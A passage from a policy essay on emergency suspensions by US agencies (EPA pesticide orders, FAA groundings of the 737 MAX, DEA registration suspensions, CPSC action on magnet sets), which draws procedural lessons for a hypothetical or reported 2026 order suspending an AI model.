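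The law defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which continued use during the cancellation proceedings would probably cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which includes people. The definition also covers an unreasonable hazard to the survival of an endangered species. EPA must weigh the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide to decide whether an effect is unreasonable. It therefore has to consider the losses of people who depend on the product when it decides whether the evidence meets the threshold for suspension. The rules that Lutnick used did not require him to consider such losses.

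### The 1979 order against 2,4,5-T

EPA first used the emergency power on 28 February 1979, to suspend most uses of two related weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Both contained traces of TCDD, a manufacturing by-product that harmed unborn animals at extremely low doses. Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer of 2,4,5-T, had recently found more deaths among newborn rats at the lowest dose it tested. But EPA acted when it did because of a new study of miscarriages in Oregon, known as Alsea II.

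In 1978, nine women from the Alsea area told EPA that herbicide spraying in the surrounding forests had caused their miscarriages. Ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, examined their cases, and all concluded that the data did not demonstrate a causal link. EPA then asked Colorado State University for a larger study. The researchers used records from seven hospitals for 1972 to 1977 to compare the number of women hospitalised for miscarriages with the number of live births. The ratio was higher in the sprayed coastal area than in a control area in eastern Oregon or a nearby urban area, and it peaked in June. It also rose and fell with the amount of 2,4,5-T sprayed two or three months earlier. The researchers cautioned that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation". The next spraying season began in March, so EPA issued its order within weeks of receiving their report.

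Dow and twenty other manufacturers and users sued six days after the order. They pointed out that the study left out every woman whose doctor treated her outside a hospital, and said that doctors on the coast were more likely to hospitalise their patients. Some women in the control area had gone to hospitals in Idaho, which the study did not cover. The plaintiffs' statisticians found no significant link using a simpler test, and suggested that a single month, June 1976, might account for the whole effect. There had also been no obvious large rise in miscarriages at Seveso, Italy, after a 1976 accident exposed the public to large amounts of TCDD.

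In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), Judge James Harvey refused an immediate stay but let the plaintiffs question lower-level EPA officials, and heard four days of testimony in April. He compared the emergency order to a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue for the short time before a first hearing. He used the same "substantial likelihood" test to define an emergency that Corcoran had taken from earlier pesticide cases, but applied it to the three or four months a suspension hearing would take. EPA had to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, the benefits of continued use in those months, and the quality of its information.

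The plaintiffs also had to show that EPA had made a clear error of judgment, not just that it was probably wrong. Harvey took a clear error to mean that the agency's conclusions completely lacked foundation. He thought several of the criticisms seriously weakened Alsea II, but the plaintiffs had no hard data to prove that hospital practices differed between the areas. He therefore denied the stay on 12 April "with great reluctance", and added that he would not have ordered the suspensions himself on the evidence EPA had.

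Harvey was probably right to leave the order in place for a few months. He had animal evidence that did not depend on Alsea II, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the alternative herbicides were inadequate. But his test places a heavy burden on a company that has had only weeks to examine a study the government commissioned. Anthropic would have found it hard to win under that test in June 2026, because Amazon's report would probably have given the order against it some basis, even if other models could do the same work.

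EPA had no human study of Silvex. It included Silvex in the suspension because Silvex is chemically similar to 2,4,5-T and because users of 2,4,5-T would probably switch to it.

### Dinoseb and the growers who sued

In October 1986, the EPA issued an emergency order against dinoseb, a weedkiller sold under nearly three hundred registrations. New studies suggested it could cause birth defects in the children of exposed women and sterility in exposed men. The main danger was to farmworkers, not to people who ate the crops.

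Four manufacturers requested a hearing, which began on 20 October, but they withdrew their requests ten days later. Growers in the Pacific Northwest had no right to request one. They could ask EPA to reconsider if they had substantial new evidence, and the agency did relax the ban for the region's growers of dry peas, lentils and chickpeas. It turned down growers of green peas and snap beans on 1 April 1987, and had not yet decided about raspberries and cucumbers when the growers went to court two days later, with the growing season starting. They needed a manufacturer's consent to do so, and Cedar Chemical gave it. Under such a rule, Legion would have needed Anthropic's consent to challenge the June 2026 order, and probably would not have got it.

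In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), Judge Alex Kozinski described how EPA had estimated the growers' losses. Its staff had about two weeks to assess nearly a hundred uses of dinoseb and started with the crops on which farmers used it most. They reached green peas and snap beans but, as an EPA economist testified, "flat ran out of resources" before getting to raspberries or cucumbers. The agency's summary listed the weedkiller paraquat as an alternative for raspberries and similar berries, although nobody could legally use it on them for that purpose. EPA had also decided not to use outside sources for its estimates because suspension proceedings were "sensitive".

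National averages hid the harm to growers in the Northwest. Pea farmers there needed dinoseb to control black nightshade, whose toxic berries are about the size of a pea, and processors would reject a contaminated harvest. The region also grew 95% of the country's commercial raspberries, and its growers competed with Canadians who could still use dinoseb. Growers in the region could have lost $39.2 million that year, not counting food processors' losses.

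The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the order was arbitrary. It accepted that the danger might outweigh even these losses, but EPA could not weigh the two without investigating the losses. The timing made this failure harder to excuse, because the main reason for the emergency, the autumn spraying of potatoes, had passed by the time EPA published the order. Farmers in the Northwest would not spray until March or April, so the agency could have held a full suspension hearing over the winter. The court said that its ruling depended on these facts, and that EPA does not always have to study every region before acting against an imminent threat to health.

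The growers won but could not use dinoseb immediately. The trial judge had allowed its use on their crops under twelve conditions, including protective clothing, a ban on aerial spraying and a limit of 80 acres a day per worker. The appeals court thought such an order sensible but vacated it, because the statute allows a court only to grant or refuse a stay. The trial judge had to decide again, this time between the complete ban and no ban. EPA could still have imposed narrower restrictions itself. A law on AI suspensions should let the judge impose narrower restrictions too, for example by restoring a model to hospitals while the developer repairs a safeguard.

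Judge Norris dissented because he thought the growers had no right to sue once the manufacturers had given up their hearing. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (1989) agreed with him and said the court was also wrong about the order. Farmworkers and their unions had asked the Supreme Court to take the case, partly because they feared that EPA would stop using its emergency powers. The government opposed their request and called that fear speculative, though it conceded that the ruling might sometimes make the agency more hesitant.

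By then, the manufacturers had settled. They gave up their registrations in June 1988, and EPA let some growers in the Northwest use part of the remaining stock. The manufacturers could abandon their hearing after ten days, but the order threatened a whole year's crop for some growers. An AI developer with a newer model to sell might lose interest in a suspended one just as quickly, so users need some way to be heard even when the developer stops contesting the suspension.

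### DCPA, almost forty years later

On 2 August 2024, EPA suspended DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used mainly on broccoli, cabbage, onions and similar crops. EPA (2024) described this as its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, which fits the date of the dinoseb order.

EPA had spent years trying to get the evidence. In 2013, it told AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to submit more than twenty studies, including one on how DCPA affects the thyroid before and after birth. The thyroid study was due in January 2016, but AMVAC did not deliver it until August 2022, four months after EPA began proceedings to suspend the registration over missing data. EPA suspended the registration in August 2023 because other studies were still missing, and lifted the suspension that November after AMVAC supplied enough data.

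The thyroid study found lower hormone levels in rat fetuses when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at 10 milligrams. In humans, such changes before birth can impair brain development and lower IQ. According to EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), people who mixed or sprayed DCPA might receive up to 2.42 milligrams. The agency wanted exposure to be at least a hundred times lower than 0.1 milligrams, the dose at which the rat fetuses showed no harm. That margin combined a factor of ten for possible differences between rats and humans with another factor of ten for differences among people.

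American Vanguard, AMVAC's parent company, objects that EPA relied on a single study in rodents and that there are no known injuries. The second objection is weak because doctors would rarely connect a child's learning difficulties with a weedkiller the mother had encountered years earlier, so there would probably be few or no known cases even if DCPA were dangerous.

AMVAC had a better argument about its proposed restrictions. By May 2024, it had offered new label rules that, in EPA's own analysis, would protect neighbours and people working in treated fields. For those handling the product, a daily limit would have brought the safety margin to 98, just short of the required 100. EPA rejected the limit as unenforceable because nobody kept records of how much each worker handled. AMVAC had also stopped selling the product in April, but EPA could not enforce that halt either, and growers could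 still use existing stock under the old label. That stock was the more convincing reason to act immediately, because a new label would not have changed what those growers were allowed to do.

The lack of a prior hearing for AMVAC is harder to justify. EPA published its assessment of the danger in May 2023, more than fourteen months before the order. The agency estimated that an ordinary suspension proceeding would take four months, so one begun then would have ended that autumn. EPA negotiated with AMVAC instead. The delay did not make the order wrong, because workers were still at risk in August 2024, but it was partly responsible for the emergency.

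EPA did warn AMVAC. Its letter of 27 March 2024 restated the risks and said it might seek an emergency suspension. EPA also avoided the mistake it had made with dinoseb. This time it cited *Love*, consulted the Department of Agriculture and assessed DCPA's value crop by crop. It found that growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue, and that Californian growers of green onions and leeks had no comparable registered herbicide. EPA still judged that the danger outweighed DCPA's value to growers. The dinoseb ruling may have improved the emergency order, and it evidently did not stop EPA from issuing one.

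AMVAC filed to cancel its DCPA registration on 19 August, so the evidence never went through a suspension hearing. EPA (2024) announced the final cancellation on 22 October, after a public comment period. Nobody could use the DCPA they already owned, and AMVAC organised a programme for returning it.

### Who pays for a suspension

The pesticide law is unusual in that it compensates some of the people an emergency order hurts. Under its indemnity provision, 7 U.S.C. 136m, the government originally had to pay anyone, including the manufacturer, who lost money on stock of a pesticide that EPA suspended and then cancelled. The main exception was a manufacturer that knew its product did not qualify for registration and kept producing it without telling the agency.

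In 1988, Congress changed the rules on compensation. A manufacturer is now paid only if Congress approves money for that particular payment in advance. Farmers and other end users are still entitled to compensation, which comes from the permanent federal fund for court judgments. Dealers must normally seek a refund from whoever sold them the product, unless the seller warned them in writing at the time of sale that it would not give one.

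Supporters of compensation can argue that the public should share the cost of its own protection. A farmer who bought a registered product did nothing wrong, and one who expects a refund has less reason to secretly use up a banned chemical. But payments to manufacturers make taxpayers insure companies against the dangers of their own products. They can also discourage an agency from acting by making every suspension expensive. The 1988 compromise addresses both concerns fairly well, because manufacturers control most of the safety data, as AMVAC's six-year delay illustrates, while farmers have to trust the registration.

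However, the payments cover only the cost of the pesticide, up to its market value, and not crops lost without it. The raspberry growers could have claimed for the dinoseb in their sheds but not for a failed harvest. Owners also receive payment only if the product is eventually cancelled. If EPA lifts a mistaken suspension, they get their product back but no compensation for the season they missed.

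A similar rule would give users of a hosted AI model very little, because they have no stock to return. The nearest equivalent would be a refund of prepaid fees, but a business may spend far more rebuilding its software around another model. Congress could cover part of that expense whatever the outcome of the case, and compensate the developer only if a review found that officials lacked adequate evidence when they issued the order. The developer of a dangerous model would then bear its own losses, and the government would have a financial reason to check its evidence before suspending a model.

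## Grounding aircraft and suspending drug distributors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft need in the United States, and it can suspend or revoke them. Appeals go to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates crashes. A grounded pilot or airline can get a first answer from the NTSB within about a week. By contrast, a pesticide company that wants a hearing on an emergency order gets it from EPA, the agency that issued the order.

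### A second agency checks the emergency

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44709*, the FAA must tell certificate holders the charges and hear their answer before it acts, "except in an emergency". An appeal to the NTSB normally puts the order on hold, but the FAA can prevent that by declaring an emergency. Before 2000, a pilot had no quick way to challenge that declaration. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, pilots' unions and airline associations jointly backed a law to "provide due process to certificate holders where now none exists".

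Under 49 U.S.C. 44709(e), the holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review the emergency finding. The NTSB has no authority to extend this deadline, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*, so a holder who misses it loses the early review. The NTSB must answer within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold during the appeal. If it agrees with the FAA, the order stays in force, and the NTSB has sixty days to decide the appeal itself. The appeal hearing typically takes a day or two, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

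*Chapter 11* of the U.S. Code makes the NTSB an independent establishment of the government, while the FAA is part of the Department of Transportation. The NTSB judge who reviews an FAA emergency finding therefore does not work for the officials who made it. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets the same 48-hour and five-day limits but has the company seek review from the secretary who issued the order.

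Pilots rarely win this early review. AVweb found that none of the first 24 people who applied in 2000 obtained a stay. In 2011, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which was campaigning for new rules at the time, put the FAA's success rate at 95%. A high rate could mean that the FAA declares emergencies only in strong cases, but the rules also heavily favour the FAA. The NTSB judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true and decide only whether a stay would then be likely to compromise safety. If the FAA alleges that a pilot flew drunk, the judge must assume that he did, even if he says he was at home that day.

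The NTSB has twice softened the test. In its 2003 rule, *Practice and procedures*, it dropped an "abuse of discretion" standard it had come to see as too deferential, though commenters had wanted the FAA to bear the burden of proof. In 2012, it let judges consider evidence from the pilot but kept the assumption that the allegations are true. It said it lacked the resources to hold hearings on emergency petitions in the time available, according to AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals*.

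An independent reviewer who must accept the agency's facts can correct only exaggerated claims of urgency. That would have helped Anthropic little in June 2026, when the main dispute was whether Amazon's bypass gave anyone added capability. A similar review for AI models should let the reviewer test the evidence. This would often be easier than in aviation, because engineers can rerun a prompt in minutes, while a judge needs witnesses to establish what happened in a cockpit.

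### Why the FAA waited to ground the 737 MAX

The NTSB's fast review does not cover every FAA emergency order. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, it used a general emergency power, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), and did not suspend anyone's certificate. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), anyone with a substantial interest had sixty days to petition a federal appeals court, which had no deadline for ruling. An individual pilot therefore had a quicker route to review than an airline whose whole MAX fleet was grounded. A suspended AI model resembles the fleet more than the pilot, so if Congress copied the pilots' procedure, it would need to say that the procedure applies to products.

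Two Boeing 737 MAX jets had crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157. *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies) reported that some 40 countries barred the aircraft over the next three days, while the FAA maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. By then, American, Southwest and United were the last airlines still flying the MAX, according to AIN (2019).

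Regulators abroad grounded the new aircraft after two similar accidents. The FAA waited for evidence connecting the accidents, and received two pieces on 13 March. Investigators had learned from the Ethiopian wreckage how the controls and other moving parts were set just after take-off, and specialists had refined the satellite data on the jet's flight path. Canada acted first that day, citing satellite data, and the FAA followed within hours. In its order, the FAA claimed only "some similarities" that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". It therefore acted before a defect was proven, but only once it had physical evidence that the two crashes might have the same explanation.

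There is a case for that threshold. Accidents sometimes cluster by chance, and a regulator that grounds an aircraft after every cluster will often ground a safe one. U.S. airlines operated hundreds of MAX flights a day, so a mistaken grounding would have stranded many passengers. The wait was also short, and no MAX crashed during it.

But the FAA knew more about the aircraft than most of the regulators who acted before it. In November 2018, it had warned airlines that a faulty sensor could make the MAX push its nose down repeatedly. An internal FAA analysis from that December, which a House committee released a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Given that estimate, a second crash minutes after take-off was already substantial evidence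 of a shared cause, and the FAA should have grounded the jet on 10 or 11 March. An agency that already knows of a weakness needs less new evidence to act. The same applies to AI, where a report of a harmful jailbreak is stronger evidence if testers have previously found the same gap in the model's safeguards.

The grounding order let jets in the air finish their flights, and airlines could obtain permits to move empty aircraft for storage, repairs or tests. The people who had to find and fix the fault could therefore keep working with the aircraft. The June 2026 order made no such allowance for Anthropic's foreign employees.

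### The conditions for the MAX's return

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) called the grounding temporary, but it lasted twenty months. The order set no end date and stated only that the FAA would lift or change it once the ban was no longer needed to deal with the emergency.

In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor had triggered an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to raise it. In August 2020, the FAA published a draft of the changes it would require and invited comments. It issued the final version on 18 November 2020, the day it lifted the order. Before an airline could fly a MAX with passengers, it had to:

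- install new flight-control software, under which MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a problem, and cannot overpower the pilots;
- install display software that alerts pilots when the sensors disagree;
- add revised emergency procedures to the flight manual;
- reroute wiring to the movable part of the tail;
- test the sensors and fly the aircraft once without passengers.

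Airlines also had to give pilots new training, including simulator time. The FAA said it would inspect each newly built MAX itself before certifying it, a job it had previously shared with Boeing.

Most of these conditions addressed the way the two aircraft had crashed, and an inspector could check each one. Airlines, pilots and victims' families could all comment on the draft, an opportunity that users of Fable 5 did not have. But the FAA published the draft late, seventeen months into the grounding. It could not have specified the software in March 2019, but it could have published interim criteria much earlier, such as a requirement that no single sensor failure could repeatedly push the nose down.

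### Three weeks for a door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same plug. It did not ground 737-9s with a real door in that position or the more common 737-8.

The FAA could act so quickly because the fault was visible and the affected aircraft were easy to identify. Its first order also set the conditions for flying again, grounding each aircraft until the airline had inspected it by an approved method and repaired any faults. Working out the inspection method took up most of the grounding period. The FAA approved the final instructions on 24 January, after studying results from 40 aircraft, and Alaska Airlines resumed flying the type two days later. Investigators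 reported in February that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had apparently been missing.

One grounding lasted three weeks and the other twenty months mostly because the faults were of different types. A mechanic can find a missing bolt, but Boeing had to redesign MCAS and prove that the new version worked. AI suspensions could vary in length for the same reason. If a developer accidentally leaves a safety classifier switched off for some customers, an engineer can check each account and turn the classifier back on the same day. If the danger comes from what the model learned in training, the developer may need months to fix it, and no official can honestly promise a date for lifting the suspension.

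The FAA also had wider doubts about Boeing's quality control. On the day it approved the inspections, it refused to let Boeing increase MAX production until the company had addressed those doubts, but it did not keep inspected aircraft grounded to gain leverage. Lutnick could have treated Anthropic the same way, by restoring Fable 5 once the specialists were satisfied with its safeguards and negotiating cooperation on later models separately.

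### How the DEA suspends a pharmacy or distributor

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who handle controlled drugs such as opioids. Under 21 U.S.C. 824(d), it can suspend a registration immediately if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". In less urgent cases, it issues an "order to show cause", which starts the ordinary procedure while the business keeps operating.

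A suspended business has thirty days to request a hearing. An administrative law judge at the DEA holds the hearing and recommends a decision to the head of the DEA, who makes the final decision. The agency therefore reviews its own suspension and has no deadline comparable to the NTSB's. The suspension lasts through the final decision and any appeal, unless the Attorney General withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

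The final decision can take years. On 2 May 2018, the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana company that supplied pharmacies in seventeen states. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a federal judge temporarily restored the company's registration six days later because the company had a good chance of proving that the DEA had acted arbitrarily. The DEA held a hearing in May 2019, and its judge sent a recommendation that August. Almost four years later, the DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) revoked the registration. The DEA may well have been right about the company's conduct, but an agency that takes five years to finish a case cannot easily argue that the case was too urgent for a hearing before the suspension.

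### The 2016 law and the fall in suspensions

The statute did not define "imminent danger" until April 2016, when Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The definition requires a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur if the DEA leaves the registration in place.

The new test is stricter mainly about timing. Drug abuse counts as sufficient harm, and a pharmacy that fills forged oxycodone prescriptions will nearly always cause some, but the threat must now be immediate. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran asked only whether serious harm was likely before the ordinary proceedings ended, which could take a year. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, said that if the alleged harm was already a year old when investigators brought the case to the agency's lawyers, the agency could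 not meet the new test.

The law soon became a scandal. In 2017, *The Washington Post* and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Congress had disarmed the DEA during the opioid epidemic after lobbying by the drug industry. The Post's later account, in Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019), repeated that the change made suspensions "almost impossible". The yearly figures, from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), do not fit that explanation well:

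| Fiscal year (October to September) | Immediate suspensions | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 (law passed in April) | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Suspensions fell by more than 90% between 2011 and 2015, before the law existed. They were slightly more common in the two years that followed than in 2015.

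The inspector general's staff heard several other explanations for the fall in suspensions. One was that two operations against Florida pain clinics in 2011 and 2012, which produced 63 suspensions, had ended. That explains part of the fall. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, but only one in the next five years. Outside Florida, the average still dropped from about 26 suspensions a year to about eight.

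A court case seems to have had a more lasting effect. In February 2012, the DEA suspended a Florida warehouse of Cardinal Health, one of the country's largest drug distributors, and the company sued in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012). The judge blocked the order the next day because he could not tell from the government's evidence how the company posed an imminent threat. He let the suspension take effect on 29 February, after the government showed him more evidence. According to a DEA lawyer, the judge said he would never have blocked the order if he had seen everything at the start, and he thought the agency was "cutting corners". A DEA manager involved in the case recalled him saying that the agency could not shut down a business without telling it why, and she said suspensions slowed after that.

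The agency's lawyers then asked for more evidence, and investigators resented it. Patterson called relations between the two groups historically "toxic". One investigator said the lawyers kept losing the file on a doctor whose patients had died of overdoses, which helped delay the case for more than a year. The head of the legal section replied that a parallel criminal investigation and trouble with expert witnesses might also have caused the delay. Investigators became reluctant to propose suspensions. The DEA added that doctors were writing fewer opioid prescriptions and that more businesses had voluntarily given up their registrations.

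The Washington Times (2019) concluded that the inspector general had undercut the press campaign against the law. He cleared the law of causing the original collapse, but his staff had too little data from after April 2016 to make a finding about its later effect, so it might still have prevented a recovery. Demetra Ashley, a senior DEA official, told senators in 2017 that the law "does not stop us from doing our job", according to The Washington Times (2017). More recent numbers support her. In May 2025 alone, the agency issued seven suspensions, according to DEA's *Diversion News June 2025* (2025), more than in all of fiscal year 2017. A House bill, U.S. Congress' *DEA Enforcement and Authority Act of 2018* (2018), would have changed the standard again, but the 2016 definition is still in force.

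This history suggests that the agency's caution and poor internal relations reduced suspensions far more than the wording of the statute did. Legislators who write a threshold for AI suspensions should therefore not expect its wording alone to determine how often officials use the power. In the Cardinal case, the DEA also lost 26 days by holding back evidence it already had. If it had given the judge that evidence on the first day, the warehouse would probably have stayed closed.

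### Suspensions without a hearing in sight

The DEA's regulations require an administrative law judge to preside over these hearings. The agency had none left from 1 August 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges* (2025), but it continued to suspend registrations.

One of the businesses was SmartCareRx, a pharmacy in Orlando, Florida. The DEA investigated it for about a year, waited more than four months after finishing, and suspended it in late December 2025. The pharmacy requested a hearing in January. By mid-March it still had no hearing date, and the government's lawyers told the court that the DEA had no judge. Several days later, the lawyers discovered that the agency had recently appointed an acting judge.

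In *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia partly blocked the suspension on 23 March. He thought the pharmacy would probably win on the evidence, since the DEA had never explained how the danger could be imminent if action could wait four months. The DEA also claimed that an employee had handed over opioids in the car park on 14 March 2025, but the pharmacy said it did not buy those opioids until 18 March. The DEA accused the pharmacy of supplying about forty fictitious patients but identified them only by their initials, so the charge was almost impossible to rebut. On due process, McFadden applied *Mathews* and relied on *Barchi*, the racehorse case. The pharmacy was losing customers every week, and the government had offered no good reason for further delay.

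McFadden kept the suspension in force for the three drugs in the DEA's evidence and lifted it for everything else. The pharmacy had already offered to stop selling those three, and the DEA had not replied. His order ends when the DEA makes its final decision, so the agency can shorten it by deciding sooner. Unlike the judge in the dinoseb case, McFadden could narrow the suspension, so patients who depended on the pharmacy for other medicines could get them there again.

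Richie Pharmacal, a Kentucky distributor in a similar position, did less well. The DEA suspended it early in 2026, after thieves allegedly used a phishing scheme to steal 60,000 oxycodone pills from it. The DEA accused the company of failing to report the theft properly and failing to check its customers. According to Hefter (2026), Richie requested a quick hearing on 25 February and sued on 31 March, in *Richie Enterprises LLC v. Bondi*, because it still had no date. On 14 April, a different judge in the same court refused a temporary restraining order in a short ruling that did not discuss the evidence. Richie dropped the case in June. A pilot who received an emergency order on the day the DEA suspended Richie would have had a ruling on whether the order was urgent before Richie asked for its hearing.

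## Small magnets and the US consumer product regulator

Richie Pharmacal had to sue before any judge reviewed its suspension. With the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household goods in the United States, the agency normally has to bring the lawsuit itself.

### An emergency power that runs through a court

Under 15 U.S.C. § 2061, the Commission can ask a federal district court to act against a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. The court can order a seizure, public warning, recall, repair or refund. The Commission doesn't have to weigh the costs of such an order against its benefits before suing. Where appropriate, it must also start writing a general safety rule for the product.

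Congress loosened this arrangement in 2008. The U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* lets the Commission order companies, without a hearing, to stop distributing a product once it has notified the manufacturer and filed its suit. If the court then finds no imminent hazard, the Commission must withdraw the order. The Commission can therefore halt sales on the day it sues, but it has to prove its case to a judge. Unlike an NTSB judge reviewing an FAA order, this judge need not assume that the agency's allegations are true. The main gap is that the statute gives the judge no deadline. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, but it would have had to defend Amazon's report in court.

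For a less urgent danger, the Commission must hold a formal hearing before ordering a recall. It has to show a "substantial product hazard", meaning a defect or a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Consumers and consumer organisations can take part in the hearing, which users of Fable 5 could not do. While the case continues, a court can block sales for up to thirty days at a time.

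The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* generally requires the Commission to give a company fifteen days' notice, a summary and a chance to comment before releasing information that identifies the company's product. The Commission can shorten this period for safety reasons, and the requirement no longer applies once it files an emergency suit or an administrative complaint. If the Commission publishes inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must retract it in an equivalent manner. The officials who publicly described Amazon's bypass as a cyber weapon had no such duty.

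The Commission has rarely used the emergency route. The best-known suit, against distributors of all-terrain vehicles in 1987, ended in a settlement. Even contested hearings are unusual. The staff's appeal in the magnet case, which the commissioners heard in June 2017, was the first such appeal in two decades, according to the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law.

Companies have good reasons to agree to a recall rather than contest it. They must report dangerous defects to the Commission, so they have often already given it the evidence against them. A contested case also gives the Commission more freedom to publicise the danger, and few shops will want to stock the product while the case goes on.

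### Ten companies stop selling before any ruling

Sets of small, powerful magnetic balls went on sale in the United States around 2009. A set usually had 100 to 200 balls, each about five millimetres across. Adults bought them as desk toys and puzzles, but toddlers mistook them for sweets, and teenagers used them to imitate piercings. If a child swallows two or more, they can attract each other through loops of bowel and cut off the blood supply to the tissue between them. In its *Final Decision and Order* (2017), the Commission found that this can cause catastrophic injury or death if doctors do not remove the magnets within about eight hours. Doctors can easily mistake the early symptoms for flu.

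In May 2012, the Commission required the thirteen leading distributors to report what they knew about the danger. By July, its staff had persuaded ten of them to stop importing and selling the sets, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (10th Cir. 2016). The largest seller had closed by December. In April 2013, six retailers, including Barnes & Noble and Bed Bath & Beyond, recalled magnets they had sold. Sales totaled 2.7 million sets between 2009 and 2012, then fell to fewer than 25,000 a year.

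The Commission had achieved nearly everything a suspension could before any judge decided whether the magnets were defective, and without meeting any evidentiary threshold. Its staff were right to move quickly while children were having surgery. The companies could refuse, but few small importers can afford years of litigation.

Zen Magnets, a Colorado company, refused. CPSC's *Zen Magnets, LLC; Complaint* (2012) began an ordinary administrative case against it that August, so Zen could keep selling while the case was pending. Two other companies also fought the Commission at first but settled in 2014.

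### Whether misuse can make a product defective

Administrative Law Judge Dean Metry heard the case over three weeks in December 2014 and ruled in March 2016, mostly for Zen. He accepted that swallowed magnets could kill, but found that proper use "creates no exposure to danger whatsoever". In his view, Zen could keep selling magnets with suitable warnings and age recommendations. He required Zen to offer refunds only for magnets it had sold without warnings or recommended for children who were too young.

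The Commission's staff appealed to the commissioners, who reversed Metry in October 2017 by three votes to one. They held that a product can be defective because of misuse that its maker could reasonably foresee, and that no warning would solve the problem (a child who finds a loose magnet may never have seen the box).

Under their test, the Commission first asks whether a feature of the product creates a risk of injury, and then whether the product needs that feature to work. If the product does need it, or if a finding of defect would take the product off the market, the Commission must weigh the risk against the product's usefulness.

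The commissioners' approach suits AI models better than Metry's. Every jailbreak is a misuse of the model, so under his reasoning a developer could answer almost any complaint by pointing to its terms of use. The commissioners' weighing step also protects developers. In Amazon's test, Fable 5 found flaws using the same ability that security teams use to repair them, so an agency would also have to count what those teams would lose.

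### Commissioners who had already spoken

In September 2014, three months before Metry's hearing, the commissioners approved a general rule that effectively banned these magnets. At the meeting, Commissioner Robert Adler said children would remain at risk "irrespective of how strong the warnings on the boxes" were. Zen later asked Adler, Elliot Kaye and Marietta Robinson to step aside from its case. A fourth commissioner, Ann Marie Buerkle, agreed that they should, but they declined and cast the three votes against Zen in 2017.

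Zen sued, and the Commission agreed to put part of its order on hold. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2018), Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado found the Commission's reasoning adequate but set aside its decision because Adler's remark showed a closed mind. The Commission considered all brands of these magnets functionally identical, so Zen could distinguish its product only by its warnings and marketing, and Adler had already said that neither could work. Jackson held that one biased member invalidated the decision, since nobody can measure how much that member influenced the others. He reinstated Metry's ruling and ordered a new appeal without Adler.

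The Tenth Circuit reversed in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). The court presumes that officials are neutral, but disqualifies one who has prejudged a case or reasonably appears to have done so. It considers both what the official said and where he said it. Adler was explaining his vote on the rule, which required him to decide whether warnings could work. He had also said that he was not judging Zen's case, which he had not yet seen, and that the two proceedings had different standards of proof.

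The Tenth Circuit cleared Robinson and Kaye too. Kaye had spoken emotionally about a child who died and about kissing his own sons goodnight. He had also accused Zen of putting profits above children's safety, in a 2016 press release about a separate case. In that case, a judge had stopped Zen from reselling hundreds of thousands of magnets it had bought from another company a week before that company agreed to recall them. The court saw Kaye's accusation as a measured statement about recalled goods.

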